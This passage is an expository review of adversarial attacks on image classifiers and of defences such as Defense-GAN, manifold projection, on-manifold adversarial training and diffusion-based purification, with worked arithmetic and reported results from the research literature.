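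The other sign comes from the CW attack, which has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. Without a limit, an attacker can always replace the image with a different digit, so a working attack should succeed every time. Yet Defense-GAN kept 92% to 99% accuracy against it on MNIST. Samangouei and colleagues had run the attack for only 100 iterations, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 in most of their tests and 50,000 in one.

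Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the same 2018 conference, including Defense-GAN. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The other two were forms of adversarial training, including that of Mądry and colleagues, and none of the attacks reduced the accuracy of either below what had been claimed. Of the seven, the attacks broke six completely and Defense-GAN only partly.

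The same authors rejected the idea that a defence protects a model by making attacks take more computation. If two defences are otherwise equally robust, the one that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than the one that takes one second.

### Three ways around the problem

**Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** deals with a step that has no useful gradient. Write the defended classifier as f(g(x)), where g cleans the image. Since g is meant to return something close to its input, the attacker can pretend, for the gradient only, that it returns the input unchanged:

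∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker cleans the current image with the real defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. More generally, any smooth function that resembles the defence can replace it in the gradient calculation. Against PixelDefend, an earlier purifier built on a different kind of generative model, using the replacement in both the forward and backward directions did not work at all, while BPDA, which runs the real defence forward, cut accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

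BPDA's gradients are only approximate, so it usually needs more steps. In the two-pixel example, suppose the classifier's score is the value of the first pixel. After projection, the score is the average of the two pixels, so the best move is to raise both equally, but BPDA raises only the first. A change of ℓ2 size 0.2 then raises the score by 0.10, compared with 0.14 for the best move, because the projection removes part of BPDA's change. With a real generator, the gap can be much larger, because the projection removes most of any change that isn't along the generator's range.

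**Expectation over transformation (EOT)** deals with randomness. If the defence applies a random transformation t before classifying, the attacker works on the average result, whose gradient is the average of the individual gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

Averaging gradients over a few random samples can be enough to break a randomised defence. One of the nine defences switched off random neurons, and averaging ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget. Another randomly resized and padded images. Its inventors had considered an attack over a large set of these random choices computationally impossible, but EOT reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

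**Reparameterisation** avoids the long chain altogether. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), with h chosen so that the defence leaves its outputs alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The attacker can then leave the defence out of the gradient calculation and differentiate only f(h(z)). For Defense-GAN, the obvious choice for h is the generator G, since a perfect projection would not change an image already in G's range. The attacker differentiates through G once instead of through hundreds of search steps.

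### The partial break of 2018

Athalye and colleagues tried reparameterisation first. For each MNIST test digit x, they found the closest image in the generator's range and then adjusted its code to minimise

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong. After 50,000 steps, which took under a minute per digit, the attack had succeeded on every image. The average ℓ2 distance from the original digit was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for attacks on the same classifier without a defence. Part of the 2.1 is the distance from the test digit to the generator's range, which the attacker has to cover anyway. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would therefore have made the attacker's changes about 46% larger and stopped none of them.

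This refuted the idea behind the defence, at least for this generator, because the generator can produce adversarial examples. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) reports a similar result for larger images (128 by 128 pixels), where small changes to a latent code changed the classifier's answer.

But the attack failed against Defense-GAN as it actually runs. Gradient descent finds a code that produces an image similar to the adversarial one, rather than the exact code that produced it, and the small difference is often enough to restore the right label. The search was still inexact enough to protect Defense-GAN even when Athalye and colleagues ran it for 20,000 steps from each of 20 starts, 200 times as many steps in total as its inventors used.

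Their second attack was BPDA with a penalty on the ℓ2 size of the change. It lowered accuracy to 55%, which the main text reports as a 45% success rate. An appendix gives the success rate as 50%, apparently a rounded figure. In a conference talk that year, Athalye and colleagues listed Defense-GAN on MNIST first among a few challenges for other researchers, noting that they had broken it "only partially".

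### Searching over pairs of codes

In the 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal and colleagues began by attacking a simplified Defense-GAN that they call "invert and classify". It works like Defense-GAN, except that it rejects any input at a distance of η or more from its reconstruction.

Suppose an attacker changes a real image x into x′, with an ℓ2 distance of at most ε between them, and the defence accepts both. Let z and z′ be the codes that the search returns. By the triangle inequality, going directly from G(z) to G(z′) can't be longer than going by way of x and x′:

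‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ ≤ η + ε + η

With η = 1 and ε = 1.5, for example, the two generated images are at most 3.5 apart. Every successful attack therefore leaves behind a pair of codes whose images are within 2η + ε of each other and get different answers. The attacker can look for such pairs directly:

maximise over z and z′: L(f(G(z)), f(G(z′))), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

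where L measures how much the classifier's two outputs differ. Jalal and colleagues call this the overpowered attack, because the attacker chooses both images and, in effect, also chooses the search's mistakes. If the true maximum is small, the simplified defence is safe however badly its search performs, since any codes that the search could return are already among the candidates. The guarantee depends on the rejection step. Defense-GAN as tested in 2018 classified every image, and used the distance only as an optional alarm.

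The converse doesn't hold, because a pair with very different outputs may have no real photograph near either image. A failed search proves nothing either, since gradient descent may miss the worst pair. On CelebA, 93% of the pairs that Jalal and colleagues found met a looser distance limit, and the gender classifier gave different labels to 57% of those. Many of these faces had features of both sexes. The complete defence gave both images in every pair the same label, because its imperfect search moved the images again. Jalal and colleagues write elsewhere that the pair attack reduces the simplified defence to 0% accuracy, but on CelebA this could be true only for a perfect projector.

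### The attack on a real test digit

To break Defense-GAN itself, the attack has to start from a given test digit x with true label y and stay near it. Only one code is then left to choose. Let s be the classifier's raw scores for the ten labels, and define the margin

m(x′) = (highest score among the wrong labels) − s_y(x′)

which is positive when the classifier is wrong. The attack solves

maximise over z: E[ m(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖₂) ], subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

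This is the reparameterised attack of 2018 with one important addition, the random noise τ. The attack rescales τ to length σ and averages the margin over 100 draws. Defense-GAN's search will return an image near G(z), but the attacker can't predict which one. If the classifier is wrong about most images at distance σ from G(z), it will probably be wrong about the returned image too. The attack is EOT with simple noise in place of the search's real errors. The noise only roughly approximates those errors, because it points in every direction, while the search only returns images in the generator's range.

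The attack enforces the budget with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty weight that adjusts itself:

max over z, min over λ ≥ 0 of E[ m(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖₂) ] + λ · (0.0051 − ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784)

When the image is over budget, the last bracket is negative. The step that minimises over λ then raises it, and the growing penalty pushes the image back towards x. Within the budget, λ shrinks and the attack can concentrate on the margin. At the starting value of λ = 1,000, exceeding the limit by 0.001 costs 1 point of margin, and each further step over the limit by that amount adds 10 to λ. The full procedure is:

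1. Find the code whose image is closest to x, and start from there.
2. Generate the image, add the noise, and compute the average margin and the penalty.
3. Move z to increase the total, and λ to decrease it.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then run the whole search again several times and keep the run with the largest margin.
5. Submit G(z), without the noise, to Defense-GAN.

Step 4 of the pseudocode compares runs only by margin and doesn't check whether the final images meet the budget, though Jalal and colleagues write that theirs do.

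When Defense-GAN used 20,000 steps and 20 starts, as in the 2018 attack, noise with σ = 0.5 was enough to reduce its accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test digits to 3%. With the original 200 steps and ten starts, the search is less accurate and its result varies more between runs, and the attack needed larger noise. Jalal and colleagues therefore tried six values of σ from 1 to 3.5 for each image, which reduced accuracy to 5%.

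The 5% figure may overstate the attack's success a little. Defense-GAN is random, so six attempts give an attacker six chances of a lucky run. If the attempts were independent, a 39% success rate on each would be enough for at least one to succeed on 95% of images. Jalal and colleagues do not report how often the successful images fool a fresh run of the defence. In some of their tests on other random defences, Athalye and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting an image as a success only if the defence got it wrong ten times out of ten. The 3% result, with a single value of σ, doesn't have this problem.

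### How large is a budget of 0.0051?

Both papers describe 0.0051 as a distortion per pixel, which makes it sound tiny. If each of the 784 pixels changed by 0.0051, the total ℓ2 distance would be 0.0051 × √784, or 0.14, and nobody would see the difference. But that isn't how either paper calculates it. Jalal and colleagues divide the total ℓ2 distance by 784, so the limit on the total is

0.0051 × 784 = 4.0

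Athalye and colleagues describe their measure ambiguously, as a root-mean-square distortion normalised by the number of pixels. In their appendix, they give the distortion for the undefended classifier as 0.0019 normalised and 1.45 un-normalised. Since 1.45/784 is 0.0019, the two groups used the same measure. Jalal and colleagues say in a footnote that their maximum of 0.0051 was only the average in the earlier attack, which would make their result more impressive. But Athalye and colleagues call 0.0051 the maximum for successful attacks, so the fall from 55% to 3% took place under the same limit.

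A total change of 4.0 allows a change of 0.14 to every pixel, or a complete change from black to white in 16 of them. This is large for MNIST. In the same paper, Jalal and colleagues test adversarially trained classifiers with limits of 1.5 and 2.5, and at 2.5 the accuracy of a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues had already dropped from 90% to 76%. A change of 4.0 may even be enough to turn one digit into another. If closing one gap in a digit takes about 15 pixels, turning a 5 into a 6 requires a total change of √15, or 3.9. Jalal and colleagues show examples of their attack images but report no human labels, so some of the 97% could be digits that people would also read differently.

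The size of the perturbation budget hardly matters for judging the 2018 claims, because Samangouei and colleagues reported over 90% accuracy on MNIST under a white-box CW attack with no fixed limit. The 2019 attack shows that a competent attacker would have left almost none of that accuracy. Neither attack paper shows how Defense-GAN would do at a total perturbation of 1.5. The attacks also don't settle its robustness under the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 used for FGSM, because an ℓ2 limit lets a single pixel change by more than that. Both papers broke Defense-GAN only on MNIST, the easiest of its datasets.

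Defense-GAN's detection test would probably not have helped, because these attack images lie in the generator's range.

### Later tests of Defense-GAN

Four months after the 2019 revision, Lin and colleagues reported much higher accuracy for Defense-GAN on MNIST, with 79% under BPDA and 92% under an attack they call reparameterisation. They did not cite or test the attack of Jalal and colleagues. Their reparameterisation attack was also weaker than the original. It takes the gradient through an encoder and the generator, ∇ₓ f(G(I(x))), and uses it to change the pixels of x, so the finished image doesn't have to lie in the generator's range.

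The same warning signs appear here. The reparameterisation attack left even the undefended MNIST classifier with 72% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN scored 54% under reparameterisation and 59% under BPDA, both designed to defeat the defence, but only 34% under plain FGSM aimed at the classifier alone. Different perturbation sizes could explain some of this, but Lin and colleagues don't report them for reparameterisation or BPDA.

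One of their observations is more favourable to this kind of defence. When they attacked the classifier alone, the changes fell mostly on the background of the digit, but when they ran BPDA against InvGAN, their own version of the defence, the attack had to erase parts of the strokes. They left BPDA out of the results for CIFAR-10 and CelebA because it needed such heavy changes. But much of the change BPDA makes is wasted when the generator's range is thin, so a better attack may need smaller changes.

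In *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) introduced an inversion attack that lets Defense-GAN's search finish as usual, then takes five steps backward from the final code, uphill on the squared distance, and five steps down again. It computes the gradient through only those last five steps. In the two-pixel example, each step multiplies earlier contributions by 0.6, so the last five supply 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of the full gradient. Chen and colleagues proved that, under similarly favourable conditions, this shorter calculation approximates the true gradient. The attacker then doesn't need to unroll all L steps, the difficulty Samangouei and colleagues had relied on.

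They tested the attack on 100 MNIST images of 3s and 5s, using generators with different code lengths. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance needed to fool Defense-GAN. The published distances are for pixels scaled from −1 to 1, so they are halved here to match a scale from 0 to 1.

| Numbers in the code | Inversion attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 32 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

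BPDA becomes less effective as the code gets shorter, as expected if the projection removes more of each step. The inversion attack's success barely changes with code length, so someone who tested Defense-GAN with BPDA alone could wrongly conclude that a shorter code makes it safer. Chen and colleagues suggest that BPDA did as well as it did in 2018 because the generator used then had a long code of 128 numbers.

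Computing gradients through a long defence has also become more practical. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes two attacks on a diffusion-based purifier. BPDA with a trained stand-in left 69% accuracy. The other attack computed the gradient through the entire defence, which took two days on two large graphics processors, and an average of 28% of the initially correct images were still classified correctly afterwards.

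Chen and colleagues also examined the cleaned images that Defense-GAN passed to the classifier after successful attacks. Many were ambiguous shapes that belonged to no class. They blame "holes" in the latent space, meaning codes for which the generator produces something unlike its training images. Adding a penalty that kept codes close to the normal distribution used in training did not remove the holes. On their two-class tasks, measured by ℓ2 distance, they still judged Defense-GAN's protection comparable to that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. That verdict is much better than one would expect from the 3%, and it is hard to reconcile the two without testing both defences at the same budget on all ten digits.

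## Are classifiers reliable on the data manifold?

Classifiers make mistakes on the data manifold too, and an attacker can find them there. This is a problem for any defence that projects an image onto a generator's range before classifying it, however well the projection works. Such a defence relies on four assumptions:

1. Clean images lie near the generator's range, so projection barely changes them.
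2. Adversarial images lie away from the range, so projection removes what the attacker added.
3. The nearest image in the range belongs to the right class.
4. The classifier labels that image correctly.

A better generator could bring clean images closer to its range, but it wouldn't correct a classifier that mislabels images inside the range.

### Clean images and the generator's range

GANs can leave out things that appear often in their training data. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) compared photographs of churches with the output of a GAN trained on them, and found that the generator omitted people, cars and fences rather than rendering them badly. Projecting a photograph of a person outside a church onto the generator's range would probably delete the person, making the result useless for detecting people.

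GANs can fail to closely reproduce even their own training images. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) searched for the GAN output closest to each of 50,000 training photographs of scenes. The average LPIPS distance was 0.528 for an ordinary GAN and 0.433 for one designed to produce more variety. As a rough comparison, the diffusion attack ACA, which can add whole objects to a photograph, changed its images by about 0.38.

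Part of the problem comes from the GAN's design. A GAN usually samples its latent codes from a single connected region, and its generator is continuous, so the images it can produce also form a connected set, while real images may not. In *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018) ask whether a picture of a bird can change gradually into a picture of a cat without passing through something that is neither. If it can't, a generator that produces both must also produce some images that are neither.

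In the simplest example, real data lies at only two points, −2 and +2, and the latent code z is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. A continuous generator that produces both points must also produce every value between them. If its output rises by 40 for each unit of z, it crosses the gap over an interval of length 0.1. This is 5% of the range of z, so 5% of the samples fall in the gap. A steeper generator would produce fewer, but the methods that keep GAN training stable discourage steepness. The generator can also avoid the gap by dropping one of the two points. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (2020) describes the same trade-off in trained GANs, which divided the latent space into two parts separated by a strip that produced in-between samples.

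*Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that when the data is disconnected, a generator always has a nonzero probability of producing something outside it. That probability could be tiny, but a projection looks for the closest image instead of drawing one at random, so it can return an image between the separate parts of the data that the generator would almost never produce by chance. This may explain the shapeless digits that Chen, Xie and Zhu saw among Defense-GAN's cleaned images.

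Khayatkhoei and colleagues used several generators so that each could cover a separate part of the data. A discrete input serves much the same purpose, and the class label in an AC-GAN is one such input. Defense-GAN trains its generator without labels, so the generator has no such input.

### Do adversarial images leave the manifold?

Before Defense-GAN, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, had tested whether adversarial images are improbable under a generative model. They used a PixelCNN, which has no latent code. It predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, row by row, and multiplying the predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

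p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

They trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images and then showed it images that various attacks had changed by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The probabilities were systematically lower, although the model had never seen an attack. To turn this into a test, they ranked each new image against the N training images:

p-value = (T + 1)/(N + 1)

where T is the number of training images that are no more probable than the new one. If 499 of 50,000 training images are that improbable, the p-value is 1%.

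Low probability does not explain the classifier's errors, though. Random noise of the same size also pushed images out of the training distribution, but it lowered a ResNet's accuracy only from 92% to 87%. The PixelCNN also detected changes that lower an image's probability much more reliably than changes that raise it, which an attacker could exploit.

PixelDefend cleans an image by looking for the most probable image nearby:

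maximise p(x\*) subject to ‖x\* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

The limit ε_defend was 16 on CIFAR-10, so a pixel value of 120 could become anything from 104 to 136. Finding the most probable image within this limit is computationally infeasible, and a standard gradient method often made the image less probable. Song and colleagues therefore used greedy decoding, which goes through the image one pixel value at a time and picks the most probable value within the limit, given the values already cleaned. This may not find the most probable image, because the best choice for one pixel may lead to a less probable image overall.

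With attacks of size 8, PixelDefend raised the ResNet's accuracy under the strongest of five attacks from 0% to 46%, but reduced its accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. Those attacks targeted only the classifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system by computing gradients through the purifier. After ten hours, the 100 images they used were still identical to the originals, which they took as evidence that such attacks are hard to find. BPDA later cut accuracy under attack from 46% to 9%. Athalye and colleagues also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

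The probability that a generative model assigns to an image is also an unreliable guide to whether the image lies on the manifold. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10, including a PixelCNN. The models assigned higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles.

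In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) propose the explanation that ordinary samples need not lie where the density is highest. Take 3,072 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, as many as there are pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. The density peaks where all of them are zero, but a random draw almost always lies between 53 and 58 units from that point, because its typical distance is √3,072, or about 55. Moving towards higher density can therefore lead away from ordinary samples. The PixelDefend paper warned of a version of this risk: too large a limit on changes to the image would turn every image into the same "mode image", which the classifier would mostly get wrong.

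Measuring distance to the manifold avoids the problem, but only if the manifold is known. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) introduces FONTS, a dataset with a known manifold. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. After a PGD-style attack with ε = 0.3, the closest unperturbed letter was almost always the original test image, so the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold. A cruder measurement on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, gave the same result.

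The result confirms that these attacks leave the manifold, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because almost any change to the pixels would do the same. Once the letter and typeface are fixed, FONTS images vary in only six ways, whereas each image has 784 pixels. If the manifold were flat, a completely random change would have √(1 − 6/784), or 99.6%, of its length at right angles to it.

Diffusion models give a similar result. They estimate the score, which is the gradient of the log-density at an image. The length of this gradient tends to grow as an image moves away from ordinary data. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) found that it was longer for images with stronger adversarial perturbations.

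*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the best theoretical case for projection. A classifier can be correct everywhere on a low-dimensional manifold and wrong at many points just off it, and each dimension the manifold lacks gives an attacker another direction in which to move off it. To resist such attacks without projection, the classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and this tube has as many dimensions as the whole image space. If the classifier is correct on the manifold, projecting inputs onto it first avoids that requirement. However, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that earlier papers on this geometry ran their experiments on synthetic data and small datasets such as EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA.

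### When the nearest image has the wrong class

Projection can return the wrong class even when the generator and the search are perfect and the attacker has pushed the image off the manifold. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) created a dataset that makes this easy to see. One class is the points on a sphere of radius 1, and the other is the points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre.

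If a point on the inner sphere is pushed straight outwards by 0.2, it ends up 1.2 from the centre, which is 0.2 from the inner sphere but only 0.1 from the outer one. The projection then moves it to the outer sphere, so even a classifier that is right about every point on both spheres will misclassify it. After a push of only 0.1, the point is 0.1 from the inner sphere and 0.2 from the outer one, so the projection returns it to the inner sphere and the classification is correct.

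The same arithmetic works for any two classes. If they are always at least D apart, an image changed by less than D/2 stays closer to its own class, but a larger change can bring it closer to the other. The earlier estimate was that closing one gap turns a 5 into a 6 at a distance of about 3.9, so a change of just under 2 is safe for that pair and a slightly larger one may not be. The attacks that broke Defense-GAN had a budget of 4.0, about twice that distance.

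The FONTS experiment couldn't reveal this problem because its projection kept the original image's letter and typeface, information that isn't available to a real defence. The problem did occur with InvGAN on CIFAR-10, where the search found images that matched the input's pixels but showed something else.

### Errors on a known manifold

Gilmer and colleagues designed the spheres mainly to test whether a classifier is reliable on the data manifold. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points in 500 dimensions, and it classified 20 million new points without a mistake.

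Their attack follows the gradient of the loss, but after every step it rescales the point to its original distance from the centre. This keeps the point on its sphere, so its true class can't change. It still found errors. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was 0.18 away on average. That is very close, since the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the same sphere was 1.25 apart.

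A simpler network shows how this can happen. It adds up weighted squares of the coordinates z₁ to z₅₀₀, after rotating the axes, and answers "outer" if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

The squared coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer, so the network classifies every point correctly only if every weight lies between 1/1.69 (about 0.59) and 1. If α₁ is 1.1, the inner point with z₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere scores 1.1, and the network puts it on the outer sphere. Random points almost always spread their length over all 500 coordinates, so weights that are too high and too low average out.

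After training on a million points, this network made no mistakes on 20 million random ones, but 325 of its 500 weights were outside the permitted range (a figure caption in the paper has 394). When training used new points throughout, all 500 weights ended up within the range. The errors were therefore avoidable, but no ordinary test set would have revealed them.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on the spheres. If it labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random inner point to the nearest error is at most about

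Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For p = 99% and n = 500, this is 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. Doubling the distance would take an error rate below two in a million. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues about latent codes rests on the same geometry. In high dimensions, a region that covers 1% of the sphere has to come close to almost everything else.

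The bound applies only when there are errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier for the spheres that makes almost none, with or without an attack. The classifier uses distances between points. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are about r√2 apart, or 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer. The classifier links all pairs closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, which connects the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated, even after small perturbations.

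Images are also less symmetrical than spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data but was an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A real network with a lower error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so high-dimensional geometry does not force MNIST classifiers to be that fragile. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also says that the spheres result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

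### On-manifold errors in pictures

For images, Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold with a separate generative model for each class. They took the latent code of a test image and changed each number in it by up to 0.3 to raise the classifier's loss. The successful changes removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, whereas a pixel attack adds what looks like random noise. These images were considerably harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

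They then trained classifiers on sets of 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell. The success rate of the ordinary pixel attack hardly changed unless the network had adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake that a test set measures.

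The link was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but looser on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models were less accurate. On CelebA, most of the on-manifold images were not very realistic. The paper's definition requires the true class to remain the most probable one for the altered image, but the experiments relied on the class-specific generators to ensure this. Song's AC-GAN attack had the same weakness before people checked its images.

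If they are right, more data should make classifiers more reliable on the manifold, which would help defences that project inputs onto it, such as Defense-GAN. But *Adversarial Spheres* suggests that classifiers would have to become extremely reliable. An attacker needs only one error, and a network whose error rate is too low to measure can still have errors close to nearly every point.

### Why projection can't correct a generated attack

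This connects the two uses of generative models. Suppose that an attacker searches the defender's own generator and finds an unrestricted adversarial example, x = G(z). A perfect projection returns x unchanged, so

f(projection of x) = f(x) ≠ o(x)

Making Defense-GAN's projection more accurate doesn't help when the classifier mislabels images that the generator can produce. Such images are not rare, as Song et al. showed by searching the latent space of AC-GANs.

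Two things can hinder the attacker. The defender may use a different generator whose range doesn't contain x, in which case the projection will change the image and may correct the label. A white-box attacker can avoid this by using the defender's generator. The projection may also be inexact, as Defense-GAN's was, though the 2019 attack by Jalal and colleagues overcame that.

An attacker who must stay close to a particular photograph has a harder task. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that a generator's range often misses the adversarial region inside a tight norm budget, because the range has few dimensions and reproduces the photograph imperfectly. But a generator that can't produce an image within that budget also can't reproduce the clean photograph accurately. Improving the generator so that it reproduces clean images better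 also gives the attacker more images to search.

### Training on the generator's mistakes

If the classifier is at fault, the obvious remedy is to train it on the images it gets wrong. Jalal and colleagues did this in their Robust Manifold Defense, which uses their attack on pairs of latent codes to produce training examples. In its general form, training minimises

μ · max over z, z′ of L(f(G(z)), f(G(z′))) + (1 − μ) · (average loss on labelled training images)

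where the two generated images must be close together and μ sets the balance. The left-hand term asks the classifier to give nearby images similar answers. It needs no labels, so it can also punish a classifier for correctly noticing that two nearby images belong to different classes. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that a poor generator requires a looser distance limit, which could make the classifier too cautious.

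For MNIST, they started from a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, and used the decoder of a VAE as the generator. They then repeated this cycle about ten times:

1. Find 50 pairs of codes whose images are close but get different answers.
2. Take one small training step that brings the answers together.
3. Run five more passes of ordinary adversarial training through the training set.

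The finished classifier labels images without projecting them first. The table compares its accuracy on MNIST test digits with that of the original method and TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against consistency under attack.

| PGD attack | Mądry and colleagues | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 budget 1.5, 40 steps | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
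| ℓ2 budget 1.5, 100 steps | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| ℓ2 budget 2.5, 40 steps | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |
| ℓ2 budget 2.5, 100 steps | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

All three networks were trained against an attack budget of 1.5. When the budget rose to 2.5, the two baselines lost between 14 and 23 percentage points, while the Robust Manifold Defense lost one point. These figures may be too good, because a larger budget that barely helps the attacker is one of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients.

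Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs move the network out of one solution and let adversarial training find a better one. Training may equally have found a solution where PGD's gradients are less useful. The published comparison uses only PGD, and running it for more steps can't distinguish between these explanations. A black-box attack, or one with no limit on the perturbation, could have. It is odd that Jalal and colleagues didn't test their classifier this way, given their own success against Defense-GAN.

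Too much training on pairs made the classifier fit quirks of the generator, and it could end up guessing at random. On CelebA, 10,000 rounds of training reduced the share of valid pairs with different labels from 57% to 22%, which left many mistakes or disputed cases.

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, ran a cleaner test on more varied images. They trained a StyleGAN on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories, then replaced each photograph with the closest match the StyleGAN could generate. The resulting dataset had 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images, all lying exactly on a known manifold.

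They trained the same type of classifier in four ways. The pixel attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 on the 0–255 scale, and the latent attack could change each number in StyleGAN's style code by up to 0.02. Both attacks used 50 steps of PGD in testing.

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| On pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
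| On latent attacks | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| On both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Of these figures, the one at the top right is the strongest evidence against projection. The latent attack never leaves the generator's range, so even a perfect projection in front of the ordinary classifier would leave its accuracy at 0.3%. Training on pixel attacks raises this only to 7.2%, and the classifier trained on latent attacks still gets almost three quarters of the images wrong.

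Nobody checked whether people still saw the original class in these images, and the latent attack may have changed the class of some of them. The starting labels are also slightly uncertain, because each image takes its label from a photograph that it only resembles. However, a very large number of labels would have to be wrong to explain a fall in accuracy from 75% to almost zero.

Latent training did not improve robustness to pixel attacks, as expected if those attacks leave the manifold. Training on both kinds of attack gave nearly the best result in each column and helped against some attacks not used in training. Under an artificial fog attack, accuracy was 31.8% after training on both, compared with 19.8% after pixel training alone. The gains largely carried over to the original photographs, which don't lie exactly in StyleGAN's range.

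Latent training also improved accuracy on clean images, from 74.7% to 78.1%. Stutz and colleagues had seen the same effect on simpler data, and it was strongest when the training set was small and the generative model was accurate. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) reports a similar benefit for classifiers that detect AI-generated images. Training on images made by altering a diffusion model's starting noise to attack the detector helped it with unfamiliar images more than training on pixel attacks did.

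### Training with diffusion models

Newer work mostly uses diffusion models to supply more training images, rather than to search for images the classifier gets wrong. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds generated images to ordinary adversarial training, and also trains the classifier's internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model. The combination consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, measured mainly with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that is harder to pass than PGD alone. The trained classifier runs at its normal speed, whereas a purifier has to process every image first.

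This fits what Stutz and colleagues found, since extra data improved robustness to pixel attacks only in networks with adversarial training. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) found that classifiers built on a diffusion model's features without adversarial training had some robustness and needed no extra computation to train, but were less accurate than the best adversarially trained networks on both clean and attacked images.

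AutoAttack makes small changes to existing pictures, so better scores on it don't show that these classifiers make fewer mistakes on the manifold. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a classifier trained only against pixel attacks still misclassified 93% of the latent attack's images.

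## Does purification work better with diffusion models?

Purification works far better with diffusion models than with GANs, though not as well as the first tests suggested. On CIFAR-10, Defense-GAN left a classifier with 44% accuracy on clean images. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) reported 89% accuracy on clean images with a method called DiffPure. They also reported 70.64% accuracy under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, but later attacks with the same budget cut that to about 42%.

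### Adding noise and taking it away

DiffPure puts an ordinary pre-trained diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. For an incoming image x, which may be adversarial, it works like this:

1. Choose a noise level t\*, well short of pure noise.
2. Add Gaussian noise to x to bring it to that level, which takes a single operation.
3. Run the model's usual denoising steps from t\* back to 0.
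4. Classify the result.

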